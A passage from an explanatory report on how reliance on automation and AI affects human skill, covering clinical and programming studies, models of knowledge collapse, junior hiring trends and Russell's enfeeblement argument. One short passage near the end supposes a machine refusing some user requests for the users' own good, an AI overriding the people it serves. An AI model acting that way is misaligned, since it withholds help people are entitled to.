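| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while using it, but most of this gain disappeared once the team took it away and adjusted for differences between patients, so the doctors had learned little from it.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. The AI also made no significant difference to their results while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no reason to lose skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

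Together, the three studies give weak evidence that doctors become less vigilant on days without AI, and no good evidence that experienced doctors lose the underlying skill. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

### Students and programmers

Failure to learn is easier to study, because researchers can teach people something new and randomly assign some of them to have help. In a trial published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave some high school mathematics students access to GPT-4, an AI model. After four 90-minute sessions, students who could use it freely scored 17 per cent lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had it. Students who used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers did not show this loss, so the harm seems to have come from letting the AI do the exercises.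 Four sessions are too few to tell whether the students who fell behind would have caught up later in the year.

Some of the harm may also come from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI did worse, though they could hardly have forgotten fractions in one session. They also skipped more problems, which the researchers took as a sign that they were unwilling to try, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

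In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment for Anthropic with 52 software engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for handling several tasks at once. According to AI Productivity, everyone had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio. One group could ask the AI model GPT-4o for help, and the other had only web search and written documentation. Everyone then took a quiz.

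The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. This gap of 17 percentage points means the group with AI scored about a quarter lower, not 17 per cent lower as some reports say. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code. The AI saved only about two minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is more believable because Anthropic sells AI programming tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

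How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who handed over the whole task may have been less interested in Trio to begin with. We therefore cannot conclude that they would have done as well as the others if told to ask questions.

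The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards on a single library, so it cannot show whether engineers who use AI every day learn less over a year or learn other things instead. It also used a chat assistant that is now old. Newer coding agents write and run whole programs by themselves, which leaves the user less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that these agents too make programmers more productive but harm their understanding.

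*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice looked more like that of someone using AI improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The suggested explanation is that qualifying for these competitions requires real skill, so those who qualify tend to use AI to learn while still practising. However, the website's records do not show who used AI, and weaker learners may simply have relied on it more.

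AI can also teach a skill well when learners still have to do the task themselves. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical trainees who used a surgical robot to practise stitching wounds in kidneys outside the body. AI showed some of them the path an expert's instruments would take. These trainees also did better than the others in tests without guidance. They made every stitch themselves, unlike the engineers who had AI write their code.

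*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in such experiments, AI often improves people's immediate performance but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how they use it. It adds that there is no proof of a widespread decline in learning, because companies that track AI use do not measure what people can do without it.

### Noticing when the machine is wrong

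A person who has lost a skill, or never had it, may still be safe if they can recognise a bad result and get help. In the simulator, nearly all of Casner's pilots said something was wrong when an instrument gave a false reading, but seven of the 16 did not work out the cause when their heading indicator was faulty. Five did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

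For programmers, noticing errors mostly means reading code and finding its faults, a skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group did particularly badly. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said they stepped through code line by line with a debugger less often when working with AI. They also seemed to read less code. This may be reasonable if the AI's code is good, but it gives them less practice at finding the errors that remain.

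People can also overlook errors that they are able to recognise. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it automation bias when a clinician accepts a machine's wrong suggestion. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that clinicians sometimes abandon a correct judgement after bad advice from AI. More practice at diagnosis may not prevent this, because the doctor already had the right answer.

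To find out whether staff lack the skill to spot a machine's mistakes or are just not using it, an organisation could give them some of the machine's output, tell them that it contains mistakes and allow them plenty of time. If they still miss the mistakes, they need training.

Automation can make faults harder to notice by compensating for them. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs. The controller opens the valve a little further each day, which keeps the temperature steady for weeks, until the valve is fully open and the temperature rises sharply. An operator adjusting the valve by hand would probably have noticed having to open it further every day. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for such unusual changes, and that they fail obviously.

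Failure to notice errors is the most serious of the three effects because it can conceal the others. The Royal Navy's doctors relied on lime juice for years because they had little evidence that it did not work. Similarly, an organisation that cannot tell when its machine is wrong will have no reason to think it needs its old skills back.

### Whether skills come back

None of these studies measured a loss of skill and then followed the same people as they resumed practice. Pedersen and colleagues came closest. They suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But they did not test the Norwegian doctors without AI during the period when they were using it, so they could not tell whether their performance fell and then recovered. The results from the centre with AI in half its rooms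 fit the simpler explanation that little or no skill was lost.

Relearning a skill is probably easier than learning it for the first time. A pilot who navigated by beacons twenty years ago may need only a few simulator sessions, while one who has always relied on the computer would need a full course and somebody able to teach it. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings about manual flying may not apply to future pilots if airlines reduce the basic training that pilots in the study had received.

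Practice also has to cover the right things. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings handled the false readings no better than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies for the unexpected.

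### The calculator objection

Few people can still do long division quickly or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone misses these skills. It may be sensible to let a machine take over a task and spend the time on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths could concentrate on examining every part of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. The researchers argue that this reliance is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

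The objection is right about calculators, for three reasons:

- **Backups are cheap.** If a shopkeeper's calculator breaks, a phone will do the same job.
- **Checking is easy.** If the calculator gives 149,760 for 312 times 48, the shopkeeper can see that this is far too high, because 300 times 50 is 15,000.
- **Relearning is quick.** Long multiplication is explicit knowledge, and an adult could relearn it from a school textbook in a few days.

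Other skills meet these conditions only in part. A backup is useful only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main system. When Casner and colleagues made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots looked at other instruments, but they had no correct airspeed indicator to compare against. Checking is hard in colonoscopy, because a growth that both the doctor and the AI have missed may cause no symptoms for years.

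How quickly people need to relearn a skill depends on how long they can do without the machine. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Its staff can then take days to work out what went wrong. If the process changes slowly, an operator may have several minutes to think. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its pilots must already have the skill. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for even a skilled person to respond, so little safety is lost when operators forget how to handle them by hand. Bainbridge argued that these failures need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

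Easy checking is probably the most important of the three conditions, since people will not turn to a backup or start relearning until they know the machine is wrong. But checking also takes some skill. The shopkeeper can do without long multiplication because a rough estimate will catch a large error, but someone who had never learned any arithmetic might accept 149,760. Similarly, programmers who let AI write their code need to be able to read it and find its faults, unless they have another reliable way to check it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers with AI fell furthest behind in this ability.

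## How AI could interrupt the training of the next generation

Most programmers who can find the faults in AI's code learned how by writing code themselves. The people who replace them when they retire will have started work after AI took over much of that writing. Succession, the passing of expertise from experienced workers to their replacements, can fail even if nobody's skill decays, because novices usually learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks, and AI often takes over those tasks first.

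Researchers have built several mathematical models of how this might happen. The models help us work out what would have to be true for AI to deplete a society's expertise, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

### Novices who pay with their labour

A junior lawyer who checks documents for a partner provides cheap help and, in return, sees how an expert decides what matters. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, first circulated in 2025, Ide (2026) uses this exchange to explain how AI could weaken training without putting any novice out of work.

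Novices cannot easily borrow money to pay a partner for training, because much of what the partner teaches is tacit. A court could not check whether the partner had taught it, and a bank could not repossess it if the novice stopped repaying the loan. Novices therefore work long hours for relatively little money in exchange. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, and the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of its applicants. When AI does the routine work, a novice's labour is worth less to the expert, and the novice has nothing else to offer for the training.

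In Ide's model, everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each expert runs one project, in which machines do some of the routine tasks and novices do the rest. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. The least skilled experts cannot afford to hire anyone, so they produce nothing.

Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 needs four novices for a project, and another expert with a skill of 4 cannot afford to hire any. All four novices learn from the better expert and reach a skill of 10. Automation then halves the number of novices a project needs. Two stay with the better expert, and the other two go to the weaker one, who can now afford to start a project. No novice loses a job, and output rises because two teams are working instead of one. But the next generation has two people with a skill of 10 and two with a skill of 4, so its mean skill falls from 10 to 7.

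In the full model, output grows each generation by a factor of (N − I)^θ. N is the amount of routine work in a project and I is the amount machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each expert trains. θ is between 0 and 1, and is higher if exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, which lowers growth from about 30 per cent a generation to about 10 per cent. Compared with no automation, output is 68 per cent higher at first but slightly lower after three generations. Ide discounts the future as if a generation lasted ten years, so the loss would take about thirty years to appear. The best experts have too little reason to prevent this, because novices cannot pay them for the later income that good training brings.

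Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts time. If AI halves the time needed to supervise a project, the expert with a skill of 10 can run two projects with two novices each. All four novices again learn from the better expert, and their mean skill stays at 10. If AI saves even more time, the best experts will train more people than before. Ide expects this scale effect to be weak if machines are only slightly better than novices, or if the novices' remaining tasks still take most of the expert's attention. Ide thinks the fall in junior hiring so far points to a weak scale effect, but AI that saves experts more time could change that. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing doesn't harm training, and technology that creates new work for novices improves it.

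The model's weakest premise is that a novice's skill depends entirely on one mentor. First jobs do seem to matter. Ide cites a study in which economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and later published less. In another, young engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But neither study suggests that a novice who works for a mediocre expert will be equally mediocre. People also learn from books, from several bosses and from their own mistakes. In Henrich's more realistic model of skill in small populations, most learners fall short of their teacher and a few do better.

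In Ide's main result, good practice spreads more slowly but survives. In the example, the best expert's skill survives because two novices still learn it. A skill is in danger if experts train fewer than one successor each on average. If each trained only 0.8 and nobody learned in any other way, the number of experts would fall by a fifth every generation and by almost half in three. Ide mentions this case, which matters more for maintenance capacity, but sets it aside to concentrate on the milder one.

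### When good advice removes the reason to learn

A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault often explains the solution on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. If AI finds the fault instead, the engineer saves an afternoon and has nothing to write up. Using AI makes sense for the engineer, because the explanation would mostly have helped strangers.

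Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when everybody makes this choice. They distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from knowledge of one person's own situation. A good decision needs both. An investor, for example, has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can afford. People usually acquire the two together, so the effort they put into their own problems also adds a little to what everyone knows. Highly accurate personal advice from AI removes much of the reason for that effort.

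General knowledge also needs constant renewal because the world changes, as when doctors face new diseases or programmers get new versions of their software. This need for renewal can produce a threshold. Suppose a trade's shared knowledge is 100 points, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and people add 10 points a year by working on their own problems. Suppose also that if the total falls below 50, people understand too little to learn from those problems and stop adding anything.

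| AI advice | Points people add each year | Where shared knowledge settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Fairly accurate | 6 | 60 |
| Very accurate | 4 | 0 |

With very accurate advice, the stock of knowledge at first falls towards 40. In the eighteenth year it drops below 50, people stop contributing, and the remaining knowledge gradually goes out of date until none is left. With slightly less accurate advice, the stock would have shrunk but not disappeared.

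Acemoglu and colleagues assume that effort declines smoothly, but they find the same kind of threshold. Beyond it is a stable state they call knowledge collapse, in which a community's shared knowledge has dwindled because few people still add to it. Personal advice is then of little use, because nobody understands enough to apply it. Collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that in professions with compulsory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it.

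In the model, moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but beyond some level of accuracy the damage to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a government first suspend personalised AI advice until people have rebuilt their general knowledge to a safe level, and then permanently cap the accuracy of that advice. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn, such as forums and professional networks, always help.

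The cap seems impractical as a policy. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider it politically infeasible. A patient with an unusual illness would want the most accurate advice, and would be angry to learn that the government had deliberately made it worse. Officials would also have to set the cap for each field without knowing how strongly people in that field respond to better AI. Better pooling doesn't have this drawback, because it makes people better off even if the fear of collapse turns out to be wrong.

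### Whether shared knowledge would really collapse

Nobody has measured how much people reduce their learning when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi regard this as the main gap in the argument. If people reduce it only slightly, the model predicts no collapse. They also point out that people may add to general knowledge by spending the time they save on harder problems.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi note that some of the reasoning once posted on the site may now take place in private chats and company wikis. It would then still exist, but programmers at other firms could not read it.

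The weakest premise of the basic model is that only people add to general knowledge. AI already helps scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues mention. In an extension of the model, they let AI generate knowledge without human effort. General knowledge then settles above zero, but it still declines unless AI contributes a great deal. AI can probably contribute more in fields where it can test its own ideas, such as programming, than in those where knowledge comes from handling a particular machine.

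In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains no older experts. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problems, so when AI solves those problems, they all cut back on learning at the same time. Real communities have senior people who spend much of their time teaching, reviewing and correcting others. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who some anthropologists think made long human childhoods possible by providing for their grandchildren. AI advice does not remove senior people's reason to work, so they would keep adding to general knowledge even if nobody else did.

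This objection is correct about complete collapse. In the invented example, if senior experts add 1.5 points a year regardless of AI, the total contribution with very accurate advice is 5.5 points a year, and shared knowledge settles at 55, just above the danger level. If the stock had already collapsed, the same experts could rebuild it only to 15. But senior experts were once novices. If AI prevents today's beginners from becoming experts, there will be fewer senior people to do this work in thirty years, and the objection will be weaker.

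*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reaches a less drastic conclusion by applying Rogers' paradox, an older result from the study of cultural evolution, to people who consult AI. Suppose a correct answer is worth £100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and finding out the truth for yourself costs £20, while copying someone else's answer is free. As more people copy, more of the answers in circulation go out of date because the world keeps changing. Copying stops spreading when only 80 per cent of copied answers are right, because copying and finding out are then both worth £80. In the end, copying makes nobody better off, but knowledge does not collapse.

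Le also gives a formula for how much an AI model will still know if its makers train it partly on the output of earlier models. The share of facts it has right settles at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

where φ is the chance that fresh human writing supplies a fact, σ the chance that copying from the previous model preserves it, and u the chance that it has changed since. If copying is perfect and 5 per cent of facts change between one model and the next, a φ of 10 per cent keeps 69 per cent of the facts right. A φ of 5 per cent keeps 51 per cent right, and with no fresh writing the share falls to zero. In Le's tests on a small language model and 2,000 fictional facts, the predictions for all but the most common facts were within three percentage points on average.

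The two accounts differ over what people do once knowledge becomes scarce. In Rogers' paradox, they go back to finding things out for themselves when copied answers become unreliable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume they do not, because the less a community knows, the less anyone gains from their own effort. Each assumption is plausible for some skills. A programmer who stops trusting AI's answers can open the manual the same day, but the shipyard at Barrow needed American designers to help it relearn the work for the Astute submarines, even though it had orders and money.

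### A claim that lost skill cannot come back

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park and colleagues claim that people's skill collapses abruptly once AI is about 85 per cent as capable as a human expert, and that recovery is then practically impossible. Their model tracks people's skill (H) and the share of tasks they delegate to AI (D), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

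dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives how fast people's skill, H, changes. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and a beginner with some skill learns faster than one with none. They forget at a rate set by β, and forget faster the more they delegate. The small number ε allows people with no skill to start learning. In the second equation, K is AI's capability. People delegate more when K is higher than H, at a rate set by γ. They also imitate one another, with a strength set by δ, and D̄ is the average amount people delegate.

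These equations imply that a fully skilled population that delegates nothing will stay that way as long as K is below 1. The lower threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation, which can tip some of them into dependence sooner. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8, so their skill collapsed close to the point at which AI overtook them. People who started with more skill might have a higher threshold. Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis.

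GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 by their own measure, an average over four tests that included medical and bar exams. If the model is right, skill should have begun to collapse since then wherever people delegate freely. The studies of doctors and programmers show nothing so abrupt, but the model does not specify how long a time step lasts, so its defenders could reply that it is too early to tell.

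There is little evidence for the model's numbers. Park and colleagues estimated β, the rate of forgetting, by taking one decline from each of four fields and calculating the rate that would produce it. A fall of 21 per cent in 12 weeks, for example, gives a β of 0.02 a week. A formula with one adjustable number can match any single observation, so the match does not support the model, as they partly acknowledge. Some of the declines, including the fall in detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy clinics, may not be losses of skill.

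A more ambitious test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted the scores closely, but Park and colleagues had no figures for how much students delegated, so they used the share of each country's population with internet access instead. Many other things changed in schools as internet access spread, and a student with a connection may use it to learn mathematics. The scores also end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they contain almost no information about the effects of generative AI.

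The claim that recovery is practically impossible is simply a mistake in the mathematics. Park and colleagues say that if AI disappeared, people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full skill, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries. With D at zero, the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). The time it takes to go from no skill to half is

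t = ln((0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε) / (α(1 + ε))

When ε is 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, so with their usual α of 0.05, recovery takes 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), the time people would need to reach full skill if they kept learning at their initial rate. In the model, they learn faster as they improve, taking 50 units to reach a tenth of full skill but only 42 more to reach half. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 78 units, which is much closer to the correct answer.

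Recovery is not slow compared with the loss. With the usual β of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 150 time units to fall from full skill to 1 per cent of it. Recovery depends only weakly on ε, which we can think of as the textbooks, courses and foreign experts that help complete beginners to start. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 46 time units to the recovery. The skill would be gone for good only if ε were exactly zero.

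The equations do allow people to become trapped in delegation. As long as AI is available and better than they are, they keep delegating everything and never begin to relearn. This result depends on the model's weakest assumption, that people decide how much to delegate by comparing AI's current ability with their own and by copying their neighbours. The basic model leaves out people who keep practising because they expect to need the skill later. Real employers and regulators can require practice, though they may not see the need for it until something fails.

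### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

All these models assume that AI leads people to do less of the work they would have learned from. One sign of this would be employers hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do a large share of the tasks.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been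 15 per cent in July 2025.

Older workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held up or grew where they use it to help with tasks they still do.

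Other studies find a similar pattern within firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found junior employment declined relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because these firms hired juniors more slowly. Ide puts the fall in junior employment at 9 per cent compared with firms that had not adopted AI. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* describes a working paper by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning on nearly 2,900 startups. Entry-level staff made up 19 per cent of the workforce at startups built around AI and 30 per cent at the others. Adjusting for the startups' industries and ages reduced the difference to about four percentage points. Kim and Koning add that if AI makes it cheaper to start companies, more startups could make up for fewer juniors at each.

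In May 2026, American postings for entry-level jobs were 7.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, while postings for senior jobs were 14.7 per cent higher, according to figures from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Beginners also faced more competition for the remaining entry-level jobs, since people with at least ten years' experience sent in 30 per cent of the applications.

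The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Employment among beginners could still have fallen, because they are a small part of the workforce.

### Other explanations for the fall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The two groups had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

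Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The American central bank began raising them eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were also cutting back. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once interest rates were accounted for, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more. The paper also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

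This is strong evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. The unemployment records miss many beginners, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Those records end in October 2025 and the graduates' job histories end in December 2024, but the gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain a decline concentrated among beginners.

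A general hiring freeze can cause such a decline in the number of young workers even if employers don't prefer older ones. Suppose a firm employs 12 people aged 22 to 25, three of each age, and hires nobody for a year. The three oldest turn 26, so this group shrinks by a quarter even though nobody has left the firm. Iscenko and Millet make an argument of this kind, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They found that postings for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. Indeed's figures for May 2026 suggest that junior and senior postings have since diverged, but those figures cover all occupations, not just the highly exposed ones.

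Remote work may also matter. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York showing that, in jobs that people can do from home, unemployment rose by a percentage point among young workers and declined slightly among older ones. One large firm seemed willing to teach juniors when they could sit near their colleagues, but avoided hiring them when they could not. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, so the two effects are easy to confuse. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that the apparent effect of AI is considerably weaker in some settings once researchers account for remote work, and that other studies find no distinct fall in junior hiring after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after a similar adjustment.

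The decline in junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI is probably real, and AI probably explains part of why it has recently widened, but nobody can yet say how much. The cause matters for succession mainly because it affects how long the decline will last. If high interest rates caused the decline, firms should hire beginners again when borrowing is cheaper, but if AI now does the work that used to pay for beginners' training, the hiring may not return by itself.

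### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

Even a lasting fall of this size would take decades to have much effect on the number of experts. Suppose an occupation hires 100 beginners a year, each takes ten years to become an expert, and each then works for another thirty, so that it has 3,000 experts. If it hired 19 per cent fewer beginners from 2023, the number of experts would not change until 2033, and by 2043 it would be only about 6 per cent lower. If it stopped hiring altogether, it would still have 3,000 experts in 2033, but a third of them would be gone by 2043 and all of them by 2063.

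An employer who resumed hiring in 2033, when the number of experts began to fall, would have to wait until 2043 for the first new experts. By then, a third of the people who could have taught them would have retired. A partial decline in hiring leaves much more time to correct the problem, as long as somebody counts trainees as well as experts.

Some of the affected occupations in the payroll data, such as customer service, would also be easy to rebuild because a new employee can learn the job fairly quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on explicit knowledge and grew faster for experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers seem to value tacit skill more while offering fewer of the jobs where young people could begin to acquire it.

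Ide's mechanism could operate even where hiring has not fallen, and these figures would not show it. Some graduates are anecdotally reported to be taking jobs at smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them, as the model predicts, but a weak job market would have the same effect. To test the model, researchers would need to know which experts each beginner worked with before and after a firm adopted AI, and how skilled the beginners were several years later.

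## The argument about depending on advanced AI for the long run

A society could use AI to keep its power stations, hospitals and payrolls running for decades while fewer and fewer people knew how to run them without it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "enfeeblement" for humanity losing the know-how to run its civilisation because machines do the work.

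### Russell's argument

The enfeeblement argument applies even if engineers make AI safe and helpful, unlike Russell's better-known warnings about AI that pursues the wrong goals. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that people might become "lotus eaters", like the sailors in Homer who ate a plant and stopped wanting to go home. He compares this future with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a vast machine feeds, houses and entertains everyone. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the machine breaks down too, and nobody alive understands the whole machine.

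The argument is mainly that people may lose their motive to learn. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimates that human beings have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. They did it because things would otherwise have fallen apart, and grades, honours and Nobel prizes developed to reward it. If machines remove the need, he thinks the whole culture of learning might decay very rapidly unless people act to preserve it. He gave CNN (2023) the example of the film *WALL-E*, in which robots run the spaceships that people live on, so nobody has a reason to learn how to run them.

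A well-designed machine could refuse some requests, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But Russell doubts that people would accept this, because effort is tiring and they could build machines that are slightly more helpful than is good for them.

He gives no data on how quickly motivation would fade, and the rate surely depends on the skill. Enjoyment keeps people studying chess almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, but it motivates few people to test electrical transformers.

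Russell is concerned with purpose and autonomy as much as with repairs. Applied to maintenance capacity, his argument needs four premises:

1. Capacities that people neither practise nor teach disappear within about a generation.
2. AI will do most maintenance, including its own.
3. AI may become unavailable, or people may need to stop or correct it.
4. Regaining the lost capacity would then take longer than the systems people depend on can wait.

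Each premise needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about every step-by-step argument from AI to catastrophe.

### Knowledge that only AI has

A skill that nobody teaches disappears in roughly a generation, since the last experts retire within about forty years. Economists' models of succession differ on whether training will ever stop entirely.

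The best objection is that AI would keep the knowledge itself. Russell expects every general-purpose AI, meaning one that can quickly learn any task people do well, to have access to all human knowledge and skills. It might preserve them better than people do, because engineers can make exact copies of the file that stores a model's skills, whereas an apprentice usually learns the master's skill imperfectly. If an AI model learned to judge whether a scratch on a warhead component mattered, engineers could copy that judgement to later machines without loss, even if nobody had put it into words. AI could also teach people, as it taught surgical trainees to stitch.

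In the 1980s engineers tried to store expertise in machines by questioning specialists, for instance about what goes wrong in jet engines, and turning their answers into programs called "expert systems". Russell told CNN that the technology was not robust enough for many of its uses. Today's models learn from examples instead, so specialists do not need to state every rule, but the models still have little to learn from if nobody recorded the work.

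The objection holds for as long as AI works, but a model's file is useless without chips and electricity, whereas a person can read a repair manual by daylight. Even a patient and knowledgeable AI tutor would not resolve Russell's worry about motives, since people who see no need for a skill may not attend lessons. The premise is therefore plausible for skills that people hold, but not for the combined knowledge held by people and stored in machines. Whether it matters that some knowledge is stored only in machines depends on how reliable they are.

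### What AI needs in order to keep running

Russell expects general-purpose AI to replace large numbers of specialists, so that anyone could in principle direct software agents and robots to design and build a bridge or a factory. These machines would also need maintenance, and separating the four levels of capacity makes it easier to see how much.

| Level | What it means for an AI model | What it requires |
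|---|---|---|
| Operate | Answering requests with an existing model | The model's file, chips, a data centre and electricity |
| Repair | Finding and correcting faults in its behaviour | All of the above, and someone or something able to recognise a fault |
| Reproduce | Training an equivalent model from the beginning | Many more chips, training data, software and staff who know the method |
| Redesign | Developing a better model, or one for different chips | Researchers as well |

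Advanced AI runs on equipment from a long chain of suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Taiwan as central to the production of AI chips. Because a conflict there could cut off the supply, the paper recommends that the United States make more of its own. It also notes that the transformers in electricity grids can take years to replace. Without a working transformer, a data centre could stand idle even if it had plenty of chips.

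People with AI expertise are less scarce than suppliers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a single petition in July 2026. Some may not be researchers, but other researchers will not have signed, so the field is clearly much larger than the fifty to seventy designers who once sustained American nuclear weapons. However, rival laboratories keep their methods secret, which limits how much one firm's staff could help another. A diplomatic quarrel could also disperse a team, because a large share of the top researchers in any American government project would have to be Chinese nationals, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

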